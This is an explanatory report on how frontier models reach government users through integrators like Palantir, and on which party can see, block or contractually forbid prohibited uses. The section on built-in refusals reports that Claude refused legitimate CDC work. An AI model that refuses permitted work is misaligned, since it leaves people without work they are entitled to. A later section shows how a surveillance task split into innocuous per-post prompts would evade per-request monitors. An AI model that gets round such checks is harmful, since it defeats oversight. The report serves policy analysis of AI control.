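# Who must prevent prohibited uses when governments reach frontier AI models through integrators

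## How does a frontier model reach a government user through an integrator?

Frontier AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, are among the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Civil servants, soldiers and intelligence analysts use them to summarise documents, search records and draft plans, and many of these users get access through other companies rather than directly from the model's maker. The maker normally attaches a usage policy, a contractual list of permitted and forbidden uses, but may have little means of enforcing it once the model runs inside somebody else's software on a government network.

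In November 2024, for example, Anthropic and Palantir, a US company that builds data-analysis platforms for governments and businesses, announced a partnership. With Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, they would give US intelligence and defence agencies access to the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's AI Platform (AIP). The models ran through Amazon SageMaker, a managed service for machine-learning models, in a computing environment that the Defense Department's information-systems agency had accredited for classified data.

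The chain from a frontier model to a government user has four parties. The developer, here Anthropic, trains the model and writes its usage policy. The cloud host, here AWS, supplies the data centres and the accredited cloud in which the model runs. The integrator, here Palantir, connects the model to the customer's data, tools and staff inside a larger platform. The agency employs the people who use that platform. In practice the roles overlap a little. In the 2024 partnership, for example, the accredited environment was Palantir's own, and AWS supported it. An analyst who asked Claude for something Anthropic forbids would be using Palantir's software on AWS servers, under the agency's supervision.

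The Pentagon has since dropped Claude after a dispute over usage limits. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported the planned move in September. In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had already happened (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir still acts as an integrator, offering its military customers models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in the same way.

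### One request, from the screen and back

Palantir's public manuals give a fair idea of the sequence, though they cover the ordinary product and a classified installation may differ in detail. Palantir's *Enable AIP features* explains that, before the analyst can use a model, an administrator on the customer's side must accept the terms and conditions for each family of models and switch it on. The administrator can also restrict it to certain groups of users or certain organisations. Someone then builds the application. For a chatbot, Palantir's *Getting started* has the builder pick a model, write a system prompt (standing instructions sent to the model with the user's words), attach data and tools, and publish the result to colleagues.

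Suppose an analyst now asks which cargo ships changed their names after calling at a particular port. The analyst needs access to the chatbot, the model and the data behind it. The platform combines the question with the system prompt and "retrieval context", the records or documents it fetches from the agency's own holdings and includes with each message. The analyst has written perhaps one line of what the model receives. The platform sends the combined text to the cloud host's servers, where the model processes it and returns a text response.

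The text the model returns may be an answer or a call for a tool. If it calls for a tool, the platform runs the tool and sends the result back to the model for another round. Palantir's *Tools* describes tools that query the agency's data, run functions, trigger operations in other Palantir applications and edit records. The builder decides whether an edit happens automatically or waits for the user to confirm it. Either way, under the rules in Palantir's *Permissions*, the user must have the right to view the records and must meet any conditions on the action. Finally, the answer appears on the screen. According to Palantir's *AIP architecture*, the platform logs every action that a person or an AI agent takes.

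Much of the system that a government user works with comes from the integrator. A language model on its own turns text into text. Whether that text becomes a paragraph in a briefing or a change to a list of targets depends on the data connections and tools around the model, which the developer neither builds nor chooses. The integrator also supplies most of the controls that could restrain a user. Palantir describes controls based on the user's role, markings attached to the data and the purpose of the work, and its *AI ethics and governance* adds "checkpoints", at which staff must acknowledge and justify a decision the AI has suggested.

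These controls are narrower than the usage policy, however. The customer configures them to determine who may see or change which record. A control tied to purpose comes closest to a rule about use, but somebody would still have to translate a ban on, say, weapons design into such settings before the platform could stop a prohibited request. Anthropic could hardly do this from outside, especially because, according to Palantir's *AIP security and privacy*, staff at the outside companies that host models for AIP cannot read the prompts or the answers.

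### Why the chain exists

Governments reach frontier models through integrators largely because integrators already have the necessary security accreditation. Governments keep classified work on networks separate from the public internet, so an agency cannot send a secret document to the service that ordinary customers use. The Defense Department grades cloud environments by "Impact Level". Level 5 is the highest grade for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Level 6, the grade in the 2024 partnership, covers classified material up to one step below top secret (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Few companies hold Level 6 accreditation, but Palantir and AWS both did. Axios, in *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024), noted that this gave an advantage to companies that had already mastered the government's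 requirements.

Civilian agencies have a comparable requirement called FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services. FedScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought this approval themselves, but that the process is often lengthy and they had meanwhile offered their models through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. A developer that relies on another company's authorisation to reach agencies sooner also hands over part of the operation to that company.

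### Four routes to a government desk

An integrator's platform is one of four common routes by which a frontier model reaches a government user. The shortest is direct sale by the developer. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing office, added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue from which agencies buy at pre-negotiated prices. GSA reports more than $52.5 billion in sales through the catalogue in the 2025 fiscal year. A listing does not by itself determine who operates the model, but when the developer also runs the service, the only parties are the developer, the agency and any cloud provider the developer uses.

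The second route is the cloud marketplace, where an agency takes the model from its cloud host's catalogue. In 2024, Anthropic placed Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet in the AWS Marketplace for the US intelligence community and in AWS's separate government cloud. The agency gets only the model, so it has to write the system prompts, connect the data and keep the logs itself, or hire someone to do so. The route can also affect where prompts are stored. For models that require prompt storage, Anthropic handles the data when the customer uses its service directly, but the data stay in AWS when the customer uses Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting access to models.

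The integrator's platform is the third route, and it can contain the other two. Palantir's current catalogue offers Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The routes open to a government customer vary by model. For example, Palantir offers OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at Impact Level 5 through both Microsoft and Amazon, and Google's experimental Gemini 4 models through Google's cloud. You therefore can't identify the cloud host from the integrator alone, and a rule that assigns duties to "the host" could apply to different companies for two analysts who use the same interface.

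The fourth route is a platform that the government runs itself, with models from several developers. The Defense Department's GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with a version of Gemini. Versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed at the end of August 2026, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* ("War Department" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). The platform is open to some three million military and civilian personnel, and more than two million used it in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The developers contribute more here than they do inside AIP. OpenAI supplies a whole product, ChatGPT Mil, with its own chat window, file storage and projects, whereas Anthropic had supplied Palantir with only a model. OpenAI was also already working with the department directly. Its *Bringing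 ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) mentions a pilot with the Pentagon's AI office.

The civilian counterpart is USAi, which GSA launched in August 2025 so that agencies could test and deploy models at no cost. Here the government uses the platform, operates it and controls which models it offers. A GSA official told FedScoop that the office would act as a "curator of sorts" in choosing the models. GSA announced Anthropic's removal from USAi on 27 February 2026, on the president's orders, and withdrew that decision only after a court injunction a month later.

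### Three sources of prohibition

"Prohibited use" can mean three things, and people often confuse them. One is a use that the law forbids regardless of any contract, such as intercepting an American's calls without the warrant a statute requires. These legal limits can be hard to apply. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says in Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* that "whole armies of lawyers" are trying to interpret the phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans".

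The usage policy can also forbid lawful uses. Weapons design is the clearest case, since governments legally employ engineers to do it. When Anthropic adapted its terms for government customers in 2024, it wrote exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as uncovering human trafficking or warning of military activity. It kept its restrictions on the design or use of weapons, disinformation campaigns, censorship and malicious cyber operations. An engineer at a government weapons laboratory who asked Claude to improve a warhead would therefore have breached the policy without breaking the law. Because the policy can differ between customers, an integrator that serves several agencies may have to keep track of several versions.

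The remaining source of prohibitions is the agency's own rules. If an agency requires an officer to approve every change an AI tool makes to a personnel file, a builder who sets the tool to edit automatically has broken that rule, even if neither the law nor Anthropic prohibits the setting. The agency can discipline its staff for this.

A prohibition can come from the law, the agency's own rules or the developer's list of prohibited uses. The Pentagon has demanded models for "all lawful purposes", which would remove the developer's list and leave only the other two. The use in the warrant example would still be prohibited, but the use in the warhead example would not.

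### Seven duties

Preventing a prohibited use involves several tasks. The table uses the warhead request as an example and assumes a usage policy forbids it.

| Duty | Example |
|---|---|
| Setting the rule | The developer writes a ban on weapons design into its usage policy. |
| Blocking | The model declines to improve the warhead, or the platform withholds the simulation tool. |
| Detecting | An automated classifier flags a run of requests about warheads. |
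| Investigating | An auditor reads the logs to find out who asked, for what project and on whose authority. |
| Enforcing | An administrator suspends the engineer's account, or the developer ends the contract. |
| Reporting | The integrator notifies the developer, or an official tells the agency's inspector general. |
| Answering for harm | A court orders one of the parties to compensate people whom the weapon injured. |

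No single party is responsible for preventing prohibited uses, because each duty requires a different kind of power. Setting a rule requires authority from a statute, a contract or a chain of command. Blocking a request requires control over some step in its path, which all four parties have. The developer can train the model to refuse, the cloud host can cut off an account, the integrator can leave out a tool, and the agency can deny a log-in. Detecting a prohibited use requires access to the requests and responses. Investigating one also requires context, because a calculation of blast damage looks much the same whether it comes from a weapons designer or from someone planning an evacuation. Telling the two apart takes someone who knows the project and holds the security clearance, and that person probably works for the agency. A developer may therefore have to ask how its model was used.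 Scientific American reports that an Anthropic executive contacted Palantir to find out whether US forces had used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader.

Enforcement is also hard to keep proportionate. In AIP, an administrator who disables a family of models breaks every workflow that relies on it, so withdrawing the model over one engineer's misuse also punishes that engineer's colleagues. Suspending one account is more precise, but only the platform's administrator can do that, and the developer does not administer the platform. Reporting requires a recipient who may lawfully hear the information, and secrecy can rule this out when the user's work is classified and the developer's staff lack clearance. A court or a legislature assigns liability for harm, which can fall on a company that never saw the request.

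*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines UK and EU rules for businesses that use AI. It describes a chain of developers, deployers (who adapt the model for a purpose, as an integrator does) and users. Developers know their model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while users know their own purposes but may not know the weaknesses. No party knows everything relevant, so placing every obligation on one would make it liable for things outside its knowledge and control. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm.

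Their concern, however, is AI that does something its user neither wanted nor expected. In deliberate misuse, the user knows what is happening and the companies further up the chain do not. The principle of division still applies in that case. Their other recommendation, that the regulated user should remain the primary responsible party, is harder to apply because it presupposes a regulator outside the user's organisation. A bank has such a regulator, but an intelligence agency that uses a model in secret may be the first, and for a long time the only, judge of whether its own use was lawful.

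## Who can see and stop a prohibited use?

Often one company can see a request and a different one can stop it. At the Pentagon, Claude could refuse a request that Anthropic would never learn about. Palantir's platform logged what analysts did, but Palantir had not written the usage policy they might be breaching. Who can see or stop a use depends partly on the technical means, since a refusal trained into a model works very differently from a log, and partly on how the agency gets the model.

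### Refusals built into the model

A developer creates a built-in refusal by training the model to decline certain kinds of request. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the refusal goes wherever the weights go, including onto a classified network that the developer cannot reach, and nobody has to operate it. An integrator can sometimes soften the refusal by explaining the user's job in the system prompt, but cannot simply switch it off.

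The federal appeals court in Washington found that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users asked for, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September, the court let the Pentagon go on excluding Claude.

Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's parallel case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounted one such episode in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial Claude rather than Claude Gov, the version Anthropic trains for national-security customers, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's mission.

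The refusals had apparently blocked legitimate work. A disease agency has good reason to ask about dangerous pathogens, and somebody planning an attack might use the same words. The model receives only text, so if the system prompt says the user is a government scientist, the model can't independently confirm it. Built-in refusals therefore work much better for detecting dangerous content than for detecting a dangerous purpose. The model can refuse an authorised researcher and still answer a prohibited request phrased as routine office work.

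Anthropic has loosened some of these limits for national-security users. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the appeals case in April, says that standard models may refuse to work with classified material and that Claude Gov handles it better. The change makes commercial sense, but Anthropic gave up some of its power to stop requests from the customers it was least able to watch.

### What Anthropic could do after delivery

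According to the same brief, when Claude supported military operations through a partner's platform, Anthropic could influence the model's operation only before deployment. After that, it had no continuing access to the model and could not "operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems". It could not see directly how the Defense Department used the model or enforce the usage policy there. There was no remote "kill switch", and Anthropic's staff could not log in to a Department system to change a running model. If the Department gave cleared Anthropic engineers access, they would work under its supervision.

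Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because the Pentagon had accused it of seeking a veto over military operations. But Lin found that the government had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence, and the government had by then backed away from its claim that the company had a back door. The district court described the usage policy for the Department's work as a purely contractual limit.

Claude can refuse government requests even if Anthropic has no control over it after delivery, because Anthropic builds the refusals into the weights beforehand. They keep working after the Department loads the model, whether or not anyone at Anthropic is watching. Anthropic may not even know about a refusal until a customer complains, as in the CDC case. The CDC case and Anthropic's statements in court also concern partly different products, since the CDC had the commercial model and the statements were about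 the Pentagon's deployments.

Anthropic could not see for itself how its models were used, so it had to rely on questions and requests. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, recalled Anthropic's leaders saying at a December 2025 meeting that the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. Anthropic denied wanting any approval role in operations. Asking about a use could also create distrust. After an Anthropic executive asked Palantir about the Maduro raid, Michael cited the enquiry as a reason to fear that the company might disable its software, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the news site Bot Mutiny's account of the appeals ruling. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the use it asked about, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Department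 that the company had no objection to it.

### New versions of the model

A developer gets another chance to shape behaviour when it releases a new model. Anthropic cannot update Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Before the Department uses the new model, it and outside cloud providers test the model with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its responses with those of baseline models and people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

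Releasing a new version is therefore a slow way to enforce a rule. If Anthropic learned today that analysts were using Claude for a purpose it forbids, it could train the next model to decline such requests, but the current model would not change. The customer could also notice the change and reject the new model.

The appeals judges nevertheless took this power seriously. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority answered the point about the kill switch by noting that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Department cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to keep it from doing national-security work. In the California case, according to Lawfare,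 the government raised a similar concern about undisclosed guardrails in Anthropic's products.

Testing reduces that risk but does not remove it. Testers can try only a sample of the requests that users will eventually make, so a refusal triggered by an unusual combination of words might first appear during an operation. Lin observed that the government's record did not explain why testing would be insufficient. The developer cannot try every wording either, so it cannot be sure that a refusal will hold against someone determined to get round it.

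### Classifiers that check each request

A classifier here is a separate program that checks requests or answers for signs of misuse. It may block an answer or only record a score for someone to review later. Unlike a refusal built into the model, a classifier needs an operator to run it beside the model, keep it up to date and receive the results.

Anthropic's commercial service has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's safeguards were much weaker. According to the district court, a monitor recorded risk scores for prompts but could not intervene or change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic could not read the scores. Lin's order does not specify who read them, if anyone did, but only the government and its contractors could have. If the agency itself had approved a prohibited use, a high score would have gone to people who already knew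 about it.

In a cloud marketplace, the host can run the classifier. AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications* explains that Bedrock may use automated detection to look for breaches of AWS's own policies or of the model provider's usage policy. AWS may therefore check for breaches of rules that Anthropic wrote, though it does not commit itself there to checking every provider's rules. A general abuse detector would also struggle with a clause that applies to only one agency. If Anthropic allows an intelligence agency to do work that it forbids elsewhere, the host has to know about the exception or it will flag permitted work.

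AWS encourages public-sector customers to settle whether a use is allowed before they build anything. Its list of sensitive areas includes surveillance, facial recognition and predictive policing. AWS tells customers that some restrictions are absolute, while the provider may grant approval or an exception for others. This guidance helps agencies avoid accidental breaches, but a dishonest agency could misdescribe its project.

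### Stored logs and the people who read them

An investigator needs a record of what happened, but until June 2026 neither Anthropic nor AWS kept one for models on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS does not store customers' inputs and outputs or pass them to model providers. It runs each provider's models in dedicated accounts that the provider cannot enter. Automated systems check for abuse, but no human has access to the text. These arrangements protect a customer's secrets well, but they also mean that the customer may be the only party able to reconstruct a misuse, and only if it kept its own logs.

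On 9 June, Anthropic restricted "zero data retention", under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers, for its most capable models. Anthropic says the change applied to organisations that had previously used Claude on those terms, whether they bought it directly or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, though some could keep zero retention. Other models stayed on their old terms. The policies "follow the model", in Anthropic's words, so a customer cannot avoid them by switching clouds.

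InfoQ (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, one of the affected models, came to Bedrock with no alternative to Anthropic's required 30-day data retention. AWS warned customers that their data would leave AWS's security boundary. The stated purpose of retention was to catch new attacks and jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model past its safeguards. Stored records help because an attempt that looks harmless on its own may be recognisable alongside similar ones.

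In September, Anthropic revised the arrangement by introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards alongside Fable 5.1. Customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can check for misuse, but they can keep it in their own cloud under their own retention policies, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*. The article also notes a similar OpenAI policy from the month before. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* adds that customers can choose to hold the encryption keys and have fully automated review. Anthropic planned to phase in equivalent controls on all three big clouds through the autumn. Until the controls reached them, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention.

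A developer can therefore monitor a model on another company's cloud without keeping the logs itself. But if the review is fully automated and the customer holds the record, Anthropic probably needs the customer's help to find out what caused a warning. That may work well with a bank that wants to catch a rogue employee, but an agency whose leadership ordered the prohibited use has less reason to help.

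The change is also hard to apply to classified work. A classified network cannot send prompts to Anthropic's ordinary monitoring service, so the monitor would have to run inside the network, and its results would have to reach someone with a security clearance. Automated checks might be compatible with Palantir's promise that outside hosts' staff cannot read prompts, but human review by the developer would not be.

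Human reviewers can ask what a project is for, which a classifier cannot do. But the people who could review government prompts mostly work for the agency, or for the integrator under the agency's direction. Eyes-off handling, a rule that supplier staff may not read the government's inputs or outputs, can exclude the integrator as well. An agency auditor who finds a suspicious entry in Palantir's log can look up the user, the project and the supervisor, while an outside reviewer with the same entry might have little more than a paragraph of text and a score.

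### Permissions, suspensions and withdrawal

The agency's administrators set user permissions in the integrator's platform. If an analyst has no right to a file, the platform never fetches it, however the analyst words the prompt. This makes permissions more dependable than a model's built-in refusals for protecting particular records. Permissions do little to stop an authorised analyst with an improper motive. If the platform requires users to state a purpose, they can enter a false one, but the false statement stays in the log and may help an investigator.

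The platform's administrator can suspend one analyst, but the cloud host may see only the integrator's account, and suspending that account would cut off every analyst who depends on it. The developer is even further removed from the analyst. On Bedrock, it cannot access the accounts where its models run, so it would have to ask AWS to act.

Government bodies can withdraw a model quickly and without its developer's cooperation, as the events of February 2026 showed. After President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology, the Office of Personnel Management immediately blocked access to Claude, GSA did the same on USAi, and the Department of Homeland Security's leadership called for firewall blocks, according to records that the district court quotes.

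The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to replace Claude. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) reported that the military was still using Claude a month after the order, mainly through Palantir's Maven Smart System, and that US forces had relied on it heavily for targeting in Iran. Replacing part of a targeting system in wartime is harder than replacing a chatbot on a website. This is also why a developer's remote off switch would alarm a military customer. Stopping a prohibited use that way could also stop everything else the platform was doing, including work that protected the customer's own troops.

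### OpenAI's cloud-only design

OpenAI chose a different arrangement when it agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published on 28 February and updated two days later, says the models run only in the cloud. OpenAI operates its own "safety stack", the set of safeguards around the model, and can run and update classifiers. Security-cleared OpenAI engineers help the government on site, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". OpenAI says this architecture will let it independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines, which are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

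If this works as described, OpenAI can observe far more than Anthropic could. A classifier that runs beside the model can process the full text of a request, including any documents the platform attached, as well as the answer and any tool calls. It can also look for patterns across many requests. OpenAI can revise a classifier without training a new model, so it should be able to respond much sooner to misuse it discovers. The cleared engineers may learn from their government colleagues what a project is for, which no classifier can do.

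However, OpenAI's statement leaves open whether its staff may read individual prompts, how long anyone stores them, and whether a classifier may block a request in the middle of an operation. OpenAI's remedy for a breach is to terminate the contract. Its claim about verification was a forecast, made the day after the two sides reached agreement. Amodei reportedly dismissed the safety layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the district court quotes, though he was writing about a rival that had just won the work Anthropic was losing.

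Restricting a model to the cloud removes one way of building a fully autonomous weapon, but the contract and the classifiers have to deal with the rest. OpenAI argues that a cloud-only agreement rules out such weapons because they would need "edge" deployment, meaning a model that runs on a device in the field. That is persuasive for a drone that must keep working after it loses its data link. But a model in a data centre could still choose a target and send the coordinates to a weapon while the link is working.

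The design also applies to only one agreement, which excludes the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency. Those agencies would need a new contract. OpenAI's account of its classified deployment does not cover what the company can observe when an analyst uses one of its models through Palantir on Microsoft's or Amazon's servers.

### The routes compared

In the table, Bedrock represents the cloud-marketplace route and Claude Gov at the Pentagon represents the integrator's platform before the military replaced Claude.

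| Route | Who can examine prompts | Who keeps logs | Who can cut access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude bought from Anthropic | Anthropic's automated safeguards, and in some cases its staff | Anthropic or the customer for the most capable models; possibly nobody for others | Anthropic or the agency |
| Most models on Bedrock | AWS's automated checks, with no human access | The agency, if it chooses to | AWS or the agency |
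| Anthropic's most capable models on Bedrock | AWS's and Anthropic's automated checks | Held outside AWS's security boundary when Fable 5 launched; customer-held storage planned since September | AWS or the agency; Anthropic through its contracts |
| Claude Gov inside an integrator's platform | The agency, and the integrator where the agency allows it | The platform, under the agency's control | The agency or the platform's administrator |
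| OpenAI's classified cloud | OpenAI's classifiers; the extent of staff access is not public | Not public | The agency; OpenAI by ending the contract |
| USAi | Depends on the cloud behind the platform | Depends on the cloud behind the platform | GSA, for every agency at once |

### What a single request leaves out

Even a developer that could examine every prompt would miss some prohibited uses, because the purpose may only show in how the platform combines the answers. Suppose an agency wanted a list of everyone in a city who had criticised it online. A builder could write a function that sends the model one social-media post at a time with a yes-or-no question about whether the tone is hostile. A prompt containing that question and a complaint about road closures would look like the ones companies use to sort customer feedback.

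The platform could then run the function on two million posts and match each "yes" to a name, a home address and a vehicle registration. The matching needs no language model. No single request would contain anything to trigger a built-in refusal, and a monitor that scored prompts separately would give each one a low score. AWS might notice a large batch job, but the integrator's platform would hold the function, the connected databases and the finished list of critics.

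Government agencies hold enough data to make this a practical concern. In a brief to the appeals court, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology (ACLU and CDT, 2026) warned that AI tools applied to the immense datasets of the Pentagon and other agencies could invade privacy and make discriminatory profiling easier. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. In that case, the analyst might not recognise the prohibited use either.

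Anthropic's other red line, lethal autonomous warfare, raises the same problem. The Washington Examiner, citing the Washington Post, reported that Claude helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours by identifying and prioritising sites. Whether a strike is autonomous depends on what happens after the model answers and before the weapon is fired. A model asked to rank military sites may receive the same reports and coordinates whether an officer will study the ranking or a program will act on it. The prompt need not show whether the builder has set the tool to wait for a user's confirmation.

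Even a confirmation step may not be enough to establish whether a use is prohibited. If one officer had to approve 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break, they would have an average of about 86 seconds for each. The platform's log could show how long the officer spent on each target, but a classifier that examined only the model's inputs and outputs would not have that information.

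## Whose terms bind the government user?

A developer that cannot monitor its model or switch it off can still prohibit a use by contract, provided that whoever controls the use has agreed to the contract. Under the rule of privity, a contract binds only the parties to it. When Anthropic supplies Claude to Palantir and Palantir sells a platform to an agency, the agency signs a contract only with Palantir. Anthropic's usage policy therefore binds Palantir, but it binds the agency only if Palantir includes it in the agency's contract or the agency accepts it separately.

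Suppose a government engineer asks Claude, inside Palantir's platform, to improve a warhead. If nobody required the agency to accept Anthropic's ban on weapons design, the agency has broken no promise. Anthropic can complain only to Palantir, which has no grounds for complaint against the agency.

Developers try to close this gap in their own terms. Anthropic's commercial terms allow "Customer and its Users" to use Claude only in line with the usage policy. The users have signed nothing, so in practice the customer answers for them. Anthropic's terms for Google's cloud (2024) required the customer only to make "reasonable efforts" to have its own customers and end users comply. An integrator that copied the policy into its contracts might meet that standard even if an agency then ignored the policy. Both sets of terms require the customer to cooperate with reasonable requests for information,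 which an integrator that handles classified work may not be free to answer.

### What Palantir's terms require

Palantir's contracts with model developers are not public, but some of its terms for customers are. In January, Palantir (2026) filed its terms of service for G-Cloud 15, a catalogue from which British public bodies buy cloud services. Under these terms, the customer is responsible for all activity on its accounts, for monitoring that activity and for any breach by its users. The customer alone must ensure that its use is legal. It must also follow a separate list of "Use Case Restrictions" and deactivate an account if Palantir reasonably asks. The customer is therefore mainly responsible for detecting misuse, though US agencies may have negotiated different terms.

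The same terms put outside suppliers into two categories. "Third Party Content" includes services that the customer chooses to connect to the platform under the customer's own agreement with the supplier. "Third Party Services" are those that Palantir uses to provide its product, and the definition mentions no agreement between supplier and customer. A model developer should therefore have a contract with the customer if its model counts as content, but may have none if the model counts as a service. Neither definition mentions language models.

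AIP requires a customer's administrator to accept terms for each family of models, which may help fill the gap. But in US federal purchasing, only officials with contracting authority can commit the government, and a software platform's administrator usually lacks that authority.

Before Palantir offers a new model, it also obtains "technical and contractual guarantees" from the company that hosts the model, including a guarantee not to train models on customers' data. These guarantees protect the customer from the supplier but don't require the customer to follow the supplier's usage policy.

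### Where a usage policy ranks in a federal contract

Even a policy that reaches the agency may not prevail, because its force depends on how the government bought the model. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law specialist at George Washington University, compares the purchasing routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). Under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts, the government buys commercial products on commercial terms, so the vendor's usage policy is the starting point. The government can ask for wider rights, but the vendor must agree and often wants something in return. An agency that adds an AI feature to its existing office software usually gets it under the old licence. An agency that orders from GSA's schedule gets the terms GSA negotiated and generally cannot override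 them. Part 15 gives agencies the most freedom to write their own terms, but it is slow and they tend to avoid it for AI.

GSA's standard clause for commercial purchases, *552.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2026), makes the supplier's agreement part of the government contract. The agreement binds the agency that places the order, but not its employees personally. The clause removes terms that federal purchasing rules do not allow, such as submission to the law of a US state. A usage policy's ban on weapons design would probably remain, since no statute requires an agency to design weapons with Claude.

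If the ban conflicts with another part of the contract, an order of precedence determines which prevails. The schedule of supplies or services, which describes what the government is buying, ranks first. Core clauses on matters such as disputes and payment rank second, a standard FAR clause (52.212-5) ranks third, and the supplier's agreement ranks fourth. An agency that wrote "for any lawful purpose" into the schedule could therefore expect that wording to override a stricter usage policy in the supplier's agreement.

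The clause also lets a supplier revise only minor terms on its own after the award, while a change to the government's rights needs both sides' agreement. Anthropic's 2024 terms for Google's cloud let Anthropic update the usage policy by itself, but a new prohibition would not bind an agency with GSA's clause in its contract until the agency accepted it.

Agencies that rely on the ordinary FAR clause may have less certainty. In a 2019 Federal Register notice, the Environmental Protection Agency complained that the FAR's order of precedence was unclear and might let a supplier's agreement override the federal contract.

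When the integrator is the prime contractor, the company that holds the contract with the government, it must pass some federal terms, called flow-down clauses, on to its suppliers. Under MSI Defense's *Commercial (FAR Part 12) Items* (2024), a typical set of these clauses, MSI's suppliers must insert the listed federal clauses into their own subcontracts wherever the law requires. In most of the clauses, "Government" means the buyer, so the supplier owes its duties to MSI rather than to the government agency.

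Flow-down clauses pass the government's terms through the integrator to the developer. A usage policy has to pass from the developer through the integrator to the government, and the integrator has little commercial reason to help because it would be asking its own customer to accept restrictions the customer never wanted.

### Anthropic's exceptions for government

Anthropic tried to set terms for government users. In June 2024, it announced its exceptions for selected agencies and described them as contractual. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier on Anthropic's scale of how dangerous a model could be, so they would not automatically extend to a more dangerous model.

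After Anthropic and Palantir announced their partnership, an Anthropic employee checked internally and wrote in a public online discussion that the same terms applied to it. The employee cited a support page that listed domestic surveillance among the uses still forbidden. Sceptics replied that Anthropic had given foreign intelligence analysis only as an example of an exception and had not promised to publish the others. They also doubted that a contract would restrain an intelligence agency if Anthropic's staff could not check the use, and staff proved unable to check it at the Defense Department.

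From July 2025 the Pentagon also had a direct contract with Anthropic, a two-year prototype agreement that the company said was worth up to $200 million. Claude thus reached the military by two contractual routes. Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that when an integrator supplies a model, the developer's direct agreement may not determine how the military uses it in the field. A separate contract between the developer and the integrator may govern that use, and may give the developer different rights.

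### What each party can do about a breach

If both contracts ban weapons design and the engineer asks about the warhead anyway, Palantir can make a claim against the agency, but it must normally keep the platform running in the meantime. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that Defense Department contracts under the FAR must include a clause requiring the contractor to keep working until the dispute is over. A contractor that stops would probably be in breach itself, and would damage the performance record that agencies consult before awarding the next contract. GSA's clause similarly bars software licensors from suspending the government's rights on their own initiative. A contractor that wins its claim, months or years later, usually gets money. Under GSA's clause, a court can order the government to stop only where a statute explicitly allows such an order.

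The agency has stronger remedies. If Palantir fails to deliver, the agency can terminate the contract for default. It can also direct changes to the work, or terminate for its own convenience even when Palantir has done nothing wrong.

Anthropic's claim is against Palantir. It could seek damages, but it would have trouble proving a loss because it loses little or no money when an engineer gets help with a warhead. If its contract allows, it can instead stop supplying the model without proving a loss. Withdrawal is therefore the developer's main remedy, but it is crude. Palantir would still owe the agency a service it could no longer deliver, so a prudent integrator would insist on a long notice period.

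Tillipman observes that withdrawal also comes too late to prevent the use that provoked it. The government may not accept the withdrawal, either. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude until a replacement was ready.

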